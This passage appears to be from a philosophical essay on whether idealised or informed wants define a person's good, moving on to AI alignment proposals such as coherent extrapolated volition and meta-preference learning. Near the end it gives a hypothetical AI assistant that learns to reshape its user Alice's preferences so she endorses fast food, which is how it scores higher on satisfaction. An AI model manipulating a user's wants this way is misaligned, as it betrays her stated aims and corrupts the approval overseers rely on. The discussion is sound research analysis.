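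The order of learning is only partly a practical problem. A perfect adviser would know how every order, and every way of representing the facts, would affect her preferences. If they all led to the same verdict, the problem would disappear. Otherwise, she couldn't tell from this knowledge which verdict to prefer, and some questions about Ruth's good would have no answer.

More information would not answer the remaining objections. It can't guarantee that an adviser cares about the person she advises or wants things for that person's own sake, or that a coherent anorexic would change her mind. Imagine two fully informed versions of Ruth. One finds ambition thrilling and wants Ruth to want late nights despite everything she will lose. The other would give up the promotion for eight hours' sleep and breakfast with the children. They agree about Ruth's blood pressure and her chances of promotion,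 and each knows exactly how both lives would feel. Neither has missed a fact, so we would need some other reason to choose between them.

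## Whether idealised wants define a person's good or only track it

The two informed versions of Ruth agree on every fact but still disagree about late nights. If informed wants are evidence of what benefits Ruth, much as a doctor's opinion is, then at least one version is mistaken. But if informed wants determine what benefits her, it may be that neither is mistaken.

*Subjectivists* about well-being take the second view, that something is good for a person because she wants it or would want it under the right conditions. *Objectivists* hold that some things are good for her whether or not she would ever want them. Plato's Socrates asked a similar question about piety, whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

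Both answers cause trouble for anyone who hopes to protect people from harmful wants by idealising them:

1. Suppose sleep is good for Ruth, and a fully informed Ruth would want her to want it. Either sleep is good for her because her informed self would want this, or it is good for her for some other reason.
2. If there is another reason, it sets the standard, and her informed wants are only evidence. Someone who could find out about her good directly would have no need to ask what she would want.
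3. If her informed wants make sleep good for her, we need to know why they have this power when her actual wants don't.
4. The natural answer is that information makes her wants more accurate about her good. A subjectivist can't say this, because on his view there is no good for them to be accurate about until the informed wants have settled it.
5. Nothing in the view guarantees a healthy result. If a fully informed anorexic would still want herself to starve, then starving is good for her. A theorist could add a condition that excludes this. But if he adds it only because starving is bad for her, he is using a standard that did not come from her wants.

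Railton might refuse to choose at the first step. He held that facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear liquids good for him, and that the same facts explain what his informed self would want. But we can ask why those facts, out of all the facts about Lonnie, bear on his good. If they matter because they would move an informed Lonnie, Railton has to answer step 3. If they matter because dehydration is bad for people regardless of what they would want, then what an informed Lonnie would want is only evidence of what is good for him.

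### Enoch's watch

Objectivists can accept step 2 fairly easily, so the argument mostly threatens subjectivists. Enoch (2005) pressed it in *Why idealize?* with the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the watch's batteries and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, Enoch wrote, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". New batteries might change the time, but they couldn't make the watch more accurate.

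Giving Ruth the facts about lost sleep looks a lot like fixing a measuring instrument so that it reads more accurately. This makes sense if what is good for her exists independently of her wants and they only track it. But if her wants define what is good for her, her present wants seem to do that as well as any others.

Enoch considered several answers. One is that idealised theories get more cases right. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that many artificial theories could match our judgements equally well, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another answer appeals to ordinary practice. People try to imagine a job or a marriage more fully before deciding whether it would be good for them, and they trust their wants more afterwards. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to find out.

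He made one exception, for philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it. Sobel points out that this is a large exception, since Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories as revisions of that idea.

Marko Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, questions whether people ordinarily assume as much as Enoch thinks when they talk about reasons. They may assume only that they can get things wrong. Jurjako draws a comparison with colour. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can still specify the conditions that matter, such as daylight and normal eyesight, and someone under a sodium lamp can get the colour wrong. So a standard can depend on our responses without counting all of them. But people agree fairly well on what good light is, and they have no such agreement about the conditions under which Ruth should form her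 wants.

The challenge also applies to anyone who gives endorsed wants priority without idealising. The philosopher Robert Noggle would count the desires a person identifies with more strongly, and Enoch asks why those desires should count and the others should not. Michael Smith similarly argued in 1994 that if reasons come only from desires, there is no basis for following a second-order desire over whichever desire is stronger. An objectivist can give Ruth's considered wishes priority because they are usually a better guide to her good than her cravings, but a subjectivist needs a different explanation.

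### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel gives the example of a careful test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers vary the order of the flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and have her clean her palate between them. They don't need to know in advance which flavour she prefers, and could run the test blind. They are trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so that her preference is a response to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste.

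Sobel thinks full information does the same for larger choices. There is already a fact about what ten years of working past midnight would be like, separate from whether that life would be good for anyone. If Ruth wants that life only because she imagines it wrongly, she wants the life she imagines, not the one she would get. People in such cases say they didn't "really" want what they got. So a subjectivist has a reason, without borrowing from objectivism, to count the wants that are based on an accurate picture of what is wanted.

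He also denies that actual wants are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. The main reason to count them is to keep a person's good from being foreign to her. But counting *all* of them would include wants she herself rejects, such as an unwilling addict's craving. Most people also don't feel alienated from the wants they would have if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat.

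Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he observes that philosophers who ground value in our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. A critic who shares his doubts could challenge Sobel's ice cream example. Before the test, the taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so she may only learn from it how to get one. It is less obvious that information should have authority when it gives someone a new ultimate aim. Sobel can answer that a person who sees something accurately, and then comes to love it for its own sake, has found more than a means to an old end.

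Sobel's argument seems to show that subjectivists may idealise, but only in a limited way. He accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't give people an accurate sense of their options. So the argument doesn't support making Ruth calmer, more consistent or more like the person she wishes she were. The philosopher Dale Dorsey likewise thinks subjectivism requires idealising, though not the usual kind. He also thinks both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealising can be.

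Accurate information doesn't guarantee a good result either. A woman with anorexia may know exactly what being thin is like and still want it. Sobel's later book, *From Valuing to Value* (2016), offers subjectivists a partial reply. According to Bramble's review of the book, Sobel thinks a person's reasons depend on the informed concerns she has at every stage of her life. On this view, Ruth has a reason to sleep tonight because she will care about her heart at sixty. But if the woman with anorexia never lost her horror of gaining weight, her later concerns would be the same as her present ones.

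### Carlsmith's three problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had treated a view of this kind as his best guess about value, describes three problems with it: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. He is writing about what a person should value in general, but the problems also apply to what is good for her.

*Indeterminacy* arises because there are many reasonable ways to idealise someone, and they may produce different wants. Suppose we *inform* Ruth, by having her vividly picture what sleeping five hours a night does to her and her children, and also *reshape* her, by giving her the desires she wishes she had. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition includes both. Say her desire for late work now has a strength of 3, her desire for rest and family has a strength of 6, and informing her always adds 2 to the latter.

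| | Reshape, then inform | Inform, then reshape |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Work 3, rest and family 6 | Work 3, rest and family 6 |
| After the first change | Work 10, rest and family 4 | Work 3, rest and family 8 |
| After the second change | Work 10, rest and family 6 | Work 1, rest and family 8 |
| What she then wants for Ruth | To want late nights | To want sleep |

If we reshape Ruth first, she gains the ambition she admires in her colleagues. When she then learns the facts about sleep, they still bother her, but not enough to change her mind. If we inform her first, she stops wishing she were more ambitious and wishes instead that the accounts didn't bother her. Reshaping her then grants that wish rather than making her more ambitious. Repeating the two changes wouldn't make the outcomes match, because each Ruth is content with how she has turned out.

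A subjectivist who relies on Sobel's argument could leave out the reshaping, and then Ruth would end up wanting sleep. But information alone can cause the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist with full information would have read it. Beforehand she might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it opened her eyes. If there is no truth about value apart from what idealised people want, nothing independent can settle which description is right.

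Carlsmith allows that reasonable procedures might converge, or that we might tolerate some disagreement between them. Hardly any informed version of Ruth would want her to spend her life eating bricks, so subjectivists can still call that a mistake. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether her late nights are a mistake.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, agrees that idealising produces too many ideal selves to give a single answer, and proposes that the actual person choose which of them to trust. But Ruth admires her ambitious colleagues, so she may well choose the ambitious self. Her choice would then depend on the second-order want that we hoped to check. Horne can reply that every candidate is fully informed, so none is a bad choice. Anyone who thinks Ruth needs to sleep will still consider the ambitious self a bad choice.

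Any attempt to pick the right procedure risks *circularity*. If we use Ruth's actual opinions to pick it, nothing can correct those opinions, and some people would favour a procedure that locked in their beliefs before they had learned very much. If we use her idealised opinions, we first need to know how to idealise her. This is like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the matter by voting with the best method. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because both Ruths in the table would approve, and so might someone whose captors had brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips.

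*Passivity* is the mistake of treating a person's values as already fixed, so that she only has to discover them. Suppose Ruth-Plus has all the facts and asks what she should choose. Under the theory, she should choose what a fully informed Ruth would choose, but she is that Ruth and hasn't chosen yet. At some point she has to decide what to care about, and Carlsmith thinks ordinary people have to do this too. He grants that the puzzle is less acute for desires, which often arise without a decision. The puzzle is also more about whose values they are than whether they benefit her, since the willing addict has decided what to care about and the drug may still ruin him.

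### A good that leaves her cold

Subjectivists put up with these problems because the alternative has an unattractive consequence. Suppose a list theorist tells Ruth that knowing astronomy would make her life better in itself. She studies it with good teachers, well rested and with an open mind, and feels nothing. Suppose too that no further fact, experience or change of mood would ever make her care about it. The list theorist may be right that astronomy is a fine thing. But he is also claiming that *Ruth* is worse off without it, and it is hard to see what connects this good to her. The argument runs:

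1. What is good for a person has to suit her, and not only be good in some general way.
2. If she could know a thing fully, under any conditions whatever, and never care about it for its own sake, then it doesn't suit her.
3. So nothing is good for a person in itself unless she would care about it under some conditions.

The second step is plausible because it covers every possible condition, but this also makes the conclusion weak, since a blow to the head might make Ruth adore astronomy. To exclude such cases, subjectivists have to say which conditions count, and they then face Carlsmith's problems again. The argument also shows at most that a person must be able to care about what is good for her, not that whatever she would care about is good for her, so it doesn't support the claim that starving could benefit a fully informed anorexic. An objectivist could accept the conclusion and adopt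 a hybrid theory, on which a good must both be on the objectivist's list and engage the person.

Sobel argues that wants define a person's good. If chocolate ice cream is better for you and vanilla is better for me, the obvious explanation is that we like different things. He calls such cases "the thin end of the wedge", because it would be odd if our attitudes settled what was good for us only in trivial matters. Bramble answers that chocolate is better for you because it gives you more pleasure, and that pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, good whether or not you want it. Sobel replies that, on the most plausible account, pleasure is a feeling that someone wants in the right way.

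In another review of the book, Asarnow points out that even if Sobel is right about pleasure, some reasons could rest on preferences and others on objective values. Sobel objects that such a view is less unified and needs a way to weigh the two kinds of value against each other. These objections are reasonable, but they don't refute the view.

Bramble also suggests that we may want things because they benefit us, rather than the reverse. Perhaps everyone we know wants pleasure because it is so obviously good. Someone who felt pleasure but was indifferent to it would then be missing something, as a person might hear every note of a tune and miss the joke in it. For an objectivist, Ruth's permanent indifference to some good could likewise be a limitation, but she would be unable to see this herself and could fairly ask how anyone else could.

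### How objectivists could know

An objectivist who treats Ruth's informed wants as evidence of her good needs something to compare them with, just as we trust a watch because we can compare it with other clocks. Pointing out that nearly everyone who has had close friends is glad of them only adds evidence about what informed people want. He still has to explain why such wants should match a good that doesn't depend on them.

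Sharon Street made the difficulty worse in 2006. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) summarises her argument: another community could have used its word "good" for different properties, and no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would decide whose use was better. People in such a community might call something "good for" a woman if it raises her standing at work, and so say that late nights are good for Ruth. If we told them that late nights raise her blood pressure, they might agree and still call late nights good for her.

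Objectivists can reply that we also know truths of arithmetic without being able to explain well how we know them. A hedonist can say that anyone who has had a migraine knows that pain is bad, but that doesn't show that only pleasure and pain matter. List theorists have to defend several goods at once. Most of them rely on judgements about cases, such as Nussbaum's malnourished women, which they try to fit into a consistent theory. Street would ask why we should trust those judgements.

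Subjectivists also have a problem with knowledge, since nobody can say with much confidence what a fully informed person would want. Sobel argues that this counts in subjectivism's favour, because a philosopher who wanted to rig a theory to give the answers he liked would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to predict. Subjectivists can at least say what kind of fact they are looking for. An objectivist may know everything about Ruth's sleep, moods and friendships and still have to explain how any of it bears on her good.

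### What survives on each side

Whether what people want to want may not be best for them depends on which wants we mean, and on the theory of well-being:

| Claim | If all actual wants count, as Heathwood thinks | If informed wants define her good | If her good doesn't depend on her wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth now wants to want may not be best for her | True, because it may frustrate more of her wants than it satisfies | True, because her informed self may want something else for her | True |
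| What a fully informed Ruth would want her to want may not be best for her | True, because her actual wants may favour something else | False by definition | True, because she could know every ordinary fact and still be wrong about her good |
| Our best estimate of what she would want, if informed, may not be best for her | True | True, because the estimate may be wrong | True, because the estimate may be wrong, and so may her informed wants |

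The "false" in the middle column holds only if the theorist specifies which procedure counts and sets aside what Ruth would want for other people's sake. If several procedures count and they disagree, as they did in the worked example, he can conclude only that neither late nights nor sleep is best for her and that she is wrong to be certain about late nights.

The two sides differ most over Gibbard's anorexic. A subjectivist of this kind can predict that full information would change her mind. If it wouldn't, he can't say that her second-order want to go on starving is bad for her, though he can object to it on other grounds. An objectivist can say that it is bad for her either way. So if the subjectivist is right, an AI that perfectly predicted informed wants would never be wrong about anyone's good, but if the objectivist is right, it could be wrong about hers.

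## AI designs that aim at idealised human wants

An AI that served informed wants would need a way to work out what they are. The best-known proposal is for a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

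Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want after certain changes. The AI would model people's minds, make the changes in the model, and see where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point. The AI would use it to find out what people would want an AI to do, and might then replace the procedure with one they would prefer.

### The clauses

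The definition is a string of conditions, and they draw on different things.

| Clause | What the AI works out | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | What Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was | Facts |
| "thought faster" | What he would want after another week of thought, or with a better mind | His own way of thinking, improved |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | What he would want if he had changed himself as he wishes | His second-order wants |
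| "had grown up farther together" | What he would want after years of living and arguing with others | Predictions about social life |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Which wishes it can predict, so that it leaves the other choices open | How far the predictions spread out |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Where different people's wishes support each other | How many people share a wish, and how strongly |
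| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of Fred's desires should count at all | His second-order wants |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether to rewrite or replace the procedure | The wishes it has found so far |

Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%, so coherence is not the same as majority rule.

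The first two clauses do not depend on anyone's second-order wants. Fred would ask for box B if he knew what was in it, whatever he thinks of his desire for diamonds. New information may change a second-order want, as when Ruth learns what lost sleep is doing to her and stops wishing she liked late nights, but the want doesn't determine what information she gets.

The third clause does give second-order wants control. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI can see that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky used the word "humane" for what we wish we were, as opposed to merely human.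 Kazeev and Phan's more recent appeal to people's aspirations is related to this idea.

The example is persuasive because Fred's second-order want is a good one. But the clause treats Larry's attraction to his friend Ted just as it treats Fred's hatred. Larry is ashamed of the attraction, believes it is wrong and hopes to become someone who doesn't feel it. If the AI reduced the attraction in its model of him, the modelled Larry might well be horrified that he had ever thought of asking Ted out.

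The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives second-order wants still more influence. Before the AI works out Fred's volition, it checks whether he wants a given desire included. Larry would want his attraction left out, and Mimi, who is addicted to heroin and wishes she weren't, would want her craving left out, so the AI would exclude both.

Larry might answer differently if he first learned more. Yudkowsky seems to favour putting the learning first in his reply to a reader who asked whose idea of wisdom the AI should use. He wrote that the AI can ask what definition of "wise" someone would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then ask that slightly wiser self the same question, though it can't begin by asking what a wiser person would mean by the word. This would help Larry if his shame rests on a factual mistake.

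But Yudkowsky also allowed the AI to try a different order if the first produced no coherent wishes. In the worked example about Ruth, both orders gave a clear answer. She wanted late nights if the AI reshaped her first and sleep if it informed her first, so an AI following this rule would stop at whichever order it tried first. In *CEV*, a critique of the proposal, Tomasik argues that there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate a person, and that they could give wildly different results.

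Even the "knew more" condition can change what a person wants as well as correct his mistakes. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. With enough education, he might care only about abstract mathematics. It would be odd to conclude that he had wanted mathematics all along. A commenter replied that the AI should ask the educated man what the hunter should want, not what he wants for himself. This is Railton's solution and has the same difficulties, since the educated man may not care much about hunting when he judges what the hunter should want.

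### A method instead of a definition

An extrapolated Ruth is much like Ruth-Plus, so the objections to ideal advisers seem to apply to her too. Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that the two serve different purposes. Railton was trying to say what a person's good *is*, so a single clear counterexample is a problem for him. An AI only needs a way to *find out* what is good for people, and it can tolerate some error. Similarly, a doctor can use a thermometer that is off by a tenth of a degree, even though it would be a mistake to define temperature as whatever it reads.

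This answers some of the objections well. If no mind could remember every life Ruth might lead, the AI could compare a sample of them. If learning things in a different order would lead her to a different career, the AI could treat that as a reason for caution.

This approach still faces the tracking dilemma. If Ruth's informed wants define her good, somebody has to specify which ideal adviser the AI should estimate. If they only track her good, we need a reason to think that extrapolated wants are accurate evidence of it. The clauses that rely on second-order wants provide the weakest evidence, because they correct Ruth's wants in whatever direction she already wants them to change.

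Tolerating error also works better for random errors than for shared ones. If the AI extrapolated a hundred versions of Ruth and each was slightly off in a random direction, the errors would largely cancel out. But if eighty of them shared her admiration for colleagues who work past midnight, consulting all hundred would only make the AI more confident that she should work that late too.

Later writing on the proposal sometimes offers a definition. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* is a page in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to write. It defines what is right, for a given person at a given moment, as the result of extrapolating the mind she has then. Taking a pill that made her want to murder children would not make murder right, since "right" would still refer to her mind before the pill. The page is about what is right, not what is good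 for her, but anyone who defined well-being in the same way would have to answer the objections to ideal advisers in full.

Coherent extrapolated volition can also be defended without a theory of the good. Yudkowsky called the proposal "just my attempt not to be a jerk". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* develops this defence with an example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his own figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about values might similarly accept a procedure that takes everyone into account, especially before they know the result.

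Fairness is a good reason for an AI with power over everyone to consult everyone's wishes. It could settle which wants such an AI should act on, even if some people's extrapolated wishes were bad for them. Fairness is much less useful for the assistant on Ruth's phone, which has to decide whether to dim the screen and has no rival claims to settle.

### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to go wrong and wanted the AI to be more careful the further it extrapolated. He called a volition *short-distance* if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, *medium-distance* if she would accept it only after long education and argument, and *long-distance* if she would find it incomprehensible. He thought people helping their friends should act only on short-distance volitions, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's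 lives for their own good. He did not think this limit was enough for a powerful AI. He thought an AI that warned someone his wish would kill him, then granted it because he insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

He also wanted the AI to be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That chance would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

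This rule would protect Ruth fairly well. A warning that she will regret ruining her health would need less support than a plan to make her love late nights. It would also make the AI reluctant to remove Larry's attraction. But if an extrapolated Larry warned that he would regret going on a date with Ted, the AI would listen carefully to that warning too. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo.

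Other precautions limit what the AI does with its answers. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky also guessed that people would want it to set a few simple background rules for the world rather than manage the details of their lives. An AI like that might never interfere with Ruth's bedtime, even if it was sure she needed sleep.

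As a last precaution, the programmers could appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky saw that a judge today could be wrong about the future, just as someone from 1800 who saw America in 2000 might be horrified by marriages between black and white people. The whole procedure depends on similar reactions. When critics worried that the procedure would give awful results, he replied that it draws on the part of a person that looks at an awful result and says "Yuck". In Larry's case, that part includes the disgust he grew up with.

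### Later statements

The Arbital restatement replaces the phrase about the people we wished we were with perfect self-knowledge and more self-control, or more ability to change oneself. It adds that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others, but does not answer it. Watson raised the same question about Frankfurt's addict. Giving Larry more self-control would help him resist Ted.

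Yudkowsky also became more pessimistic about building such an AI. The restatement recommends building one only for a project extremely confident in its ability to align AI, and not as a first attempt. In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), he called the proposal unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too complicated. These doubts are about whether anyone could build such an AI, and they would remain even if extrapolated wants were a perfect guide to people's good.

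A note he added to the restatement in 2023 concerns Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a flaw in one version, in which a randomly chosen member decides everything if negotiations fail. The flaw would also affect a parliament of one person's informed selves. Suppose 99 versions of Ruth want her to have a good life, which they value at 1. The hundredth despises her and would give her a life that the others value at −100. If talks fail, the expected value for the 99 is

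$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

The other versions would do better to accept any deal worth 0, so the one hostile version could demand nearly everything in return for not tormenting Ruth. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. Another fallback might avoid the problem, but choosing one because it protects Ruth from the hostile version assumes that her good matters more than that version's wishes.

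### Correcting a person's beliefs

Researchers have also tried to work out what one person would choose with better information, without extrapolating all of humanity. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of idealised preference in 2012 as a promising basis for machine ethics. A reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson's article describes how the simplest case might work, using a man who is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water:

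1. The AI builds a model that predicts the man's choices. The model correctly predicts that he will drink from the glass.
2. It separates the model into what he believes and what he ultimately wants.
3. It replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. The man now chooses water.

The second step is the difficult one. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built small models that attempted it, allowing for false beliefs and for temptation that grows as a treat gets closer. In one example, a person walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and gives in, while another takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A system that assumed people always choose what they value most would conclude that the first walker prefers doughnuts, and would struggle to explain the second walker's detour. The researchers' model could infer that both prefer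 the café.

Mimi might walk the long way round to avoid her dealer, and Larry might do the same to avoid Ted's house. Such detours are some of the best behavioural evidence that a person doesn't want to act on a desire, but a model that counts yielding to temptation as a mistake would conclude that both Mimi and Larry are better off taking them.

More recent work gives better information to the people who rate an AI's answers. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, such as whether a product had the feature the customer needed. Chatbots trained on these ratings served users better than those trained on immediate ratings. This method works well when the user's goal is clear and the only question is whether she reached it. But if Ruth is proud of having worked until two, she will give the advice to do so a high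 rating even after seeing the consequences.

All these methods need a way to tell mistakes from wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't provide one. Ruth's evenings fit the theory that she values videos and chooses sensibly, but they fit equally well the theory that she values sleep and is bad at stopping. They even fit the theory that she hates videos and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for longer would not settle which theory is right, because each can predict the same evenings, so someone has to assume what counts as a mistake.

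### Letting higher-order wants define the mistakes

Armstrong had earlier proposed that people's higher-order wants supply the missing assumption. In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), he calls these wants *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about one's preferences or about how one makes decisions. For example, a person might reject an influence on their choices, such as a prejudice, or want their decisions to have a quality they lack, such as consistency over time.

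The AI starts with the wants that a person's behaviour shows and then subtracts a bias term:

$$\text{wants the AI serves} = \text{wants shown by behaviour} - \text{bias}$$

Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. When levels conflict, the higher one wins. A man might wish he procrastinated less but also want to keep the part of his procrastination that feeds his imagination. This third-order want would overrule part of his second-order wish to procrastinate less. Armstrong allowed only one level above that, because with endlessly many levels the answers might never settle.

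The method has a clear advantage over assuming that people choose what they value, because it can identify Mimi's craving as one she rejects. Suppose behaviour shows that her desire for heroin has a strength of 9 and Larry's desire to be with Ted has a strength of 7. Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction, also has a desire of strength 9.

| Person | Strength shown by behaviour | Amount the person rejects | What the AI serves |
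|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | Heroin, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Larry | Being with Ted, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The willing addict | Heroin, 9 | 0 | 9 |

The rule treats Mimi and Larry the same way because their wants have the same structure. It would also help the willing addict get his drug. Both results follow from applying the rule correctly, since it takes account of what each person rejects but not of whether heroin or Ted is good for anyone.

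Going up another level of desire may not help. Larry thinks his shame is right, so he is glad to have it, and Mimi is glad that she wants to give up heroin. If Larry came to wish he weren't ashamed, the rule would favour his attraction, but by then he would have solved the problem himself.

The AI could also take the strength of wants into account. According to a footnote in the paper by Franklin and colleagues, which Armstrong co-authored, a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. This helps the man in the dentist's chair who mildly wishes he could do without an anaesthetic, but it could make things worse for Mimi and Larry. If Mimi's wish to be free of her craving has a strength of 6 and the craving a strength of 9, the AI would support the heroin. If Larry's desperate, shame-driven wish has a strength of 9 and the opposing desire a strength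 of 7, the AI would discourage the relationship.

Correcting beliefs first would separate the cases if Larry's shame depended on a factual mistake. If it didn't, the AI would need another reason to treat them differently. It could count all of each person's other wants, as Heathwood would, including how many heroin frustrates and how many a relationship might satisfy, but then higher-order wants would no longer always take priority. Or it could rely on a view about what is good for people. Armstrong wrote that the aim was a set of preferences "adequate for human survival and flourishing". If the AI can use that aim to overrule the result for Larry, it is using a view about what is good for people to decide what higher-order wants were supposed to decide.

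### Who chooses the conditions

Franklin and colleagues also argue that idealising still relies on meta-preferences, because its usual requirements, such as full information, plenty of time and no pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in life, not when they sit down to reflect. Such a person might object to an AI that always went by what she wants when she is calmest.

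This is convincing for calm and leisure, which suit some decisions better than others, but less convincing for information. Sobel argued that a want based on a false picture of something is not really a want for that thing, and that argument doesn't depend on whether anyone likes being informed. Fred may have no opinion about whether the AI should correct his beliefs, but he still wants the box with the diamond.

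A designer can let each person choose the other conditions or can choose them for everyone. Letting Ruth choose has the same drawback as Horne's proposal, since she may favour whatever makes her more ambitious. Choosing for her avoids this, but the designer then needs a reason for the choice. One sensible reason is that people make better decisions when they are rested, but this relies on an idea of better decisions that did not come from Ruth.

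*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a similar argument about all attempts to learn values from data. It starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. When a person picks one answer over another, she may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to fit in, and the record of her choice looks the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that designers can't solve this problem by assuming a framework, for instance that each person ranks outcomes on a single scale, and using the data only to fill in the numbers. Choosing the framework is already a judgement about values.

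The same reasoning applies to the rule that higher-order wants take priority. Larry's attraction and his wish to lose it are both facts about him. Calling the attraction a bias requires a further premise, such as that satisfying the wants people endorse is good for them. A subjectivist can state that premise openly, and every theory of well-being rests on a similar one. But Larry's case is a reason to doubt this premise, and a subjectivist can't defend it with more data about Larry.

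Spizzirri mainly objects to any set of values that stops changing once an AI is in use. Coherent extrapolated volition partly avoids this objection, because the AI can rewrite its own procedure. But revision helps only if it goes in the right direction. If Larry's church keeps praising his efforts, an AI that checks again in a year may find that he endorses his shame more firmly than before.

### Disagreement that lasts

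Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the search for one deep set of human values. They argue that much alignment work rests on an *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. Coherent extrapolated volition is one of their examples, because it treats present disagreements as errors that idealising would remove. They think the evidence is against convergence, since some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. Tomasik gives the example of abortion, which non-religious people still disagree about after long, hard thought, with some considering it wrong and others not.

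They would design AI for a society that goes on disagreeing. They compare such a society to a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, in which communities with different values stay together through courts, customs and compromise. They think an AI should learn what is appropriate in each community, let communities adapt it, keep adjusting, and answer to many authorities instead of one.

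Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. The Arbital restatement of the proposal would have the AI prevent disasters that nearly everyone opposes but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of the proposal treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, but they still object that it gives idealised wishes authority over the ones people have. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of the proposal, as a compromise between people with different values.

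The objection is strongest against a single plan for everyone. It is weaker against idealising one person's wants for her own life, because an informed Ruth and an informed Larry need not want the same things. The disagreement between the two informed versions of Ruth is closer to what Leibo and colleagues have in mind. A compromise might suit her quite well, with late nights in the busy season and sleep for the rest of the year.

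Their alternative also carries a risk for people like Larry. An assistant that does what is appropriate in his church might help him suppress his attraction, and one that does what is appropriate in the deferential wife's town might remind her of her husband's plans. Leibo and colleagues would uphold some widely held norms against extreme acts such as war crimes. But Larry's community can avoid such acts and live peacefully with its neighbours while he remains lonely.

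## AI systems that change what people want to want

An AI that tries to learn what a person really wants may change those wants in the process. Someone who talks to an assistant every day can come to want different things and to approve of different wants. Her approval is then a poor check on the assistant, because the assistant has influenced what she approves of.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then enjoy fast food without guilt and sincerely endorse what the assistant had done, even though this outcome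 would have horrified her when she asked for help.

Adaptive preferences come from a lack of options, but Alice has plenty. Her wants change because the assistant scores better when they do.

### When the AI can alter the standard

Most models of how an AI learns from rewards include a situation, the actions open to the AI and a fixed rule that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule change too. They write θ for a person's *cognitive state*, which is everything about her that affects how she rates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. We can call it her standard. If *s* is the situation and *a* is the AI's action, then the probability of what comes next is

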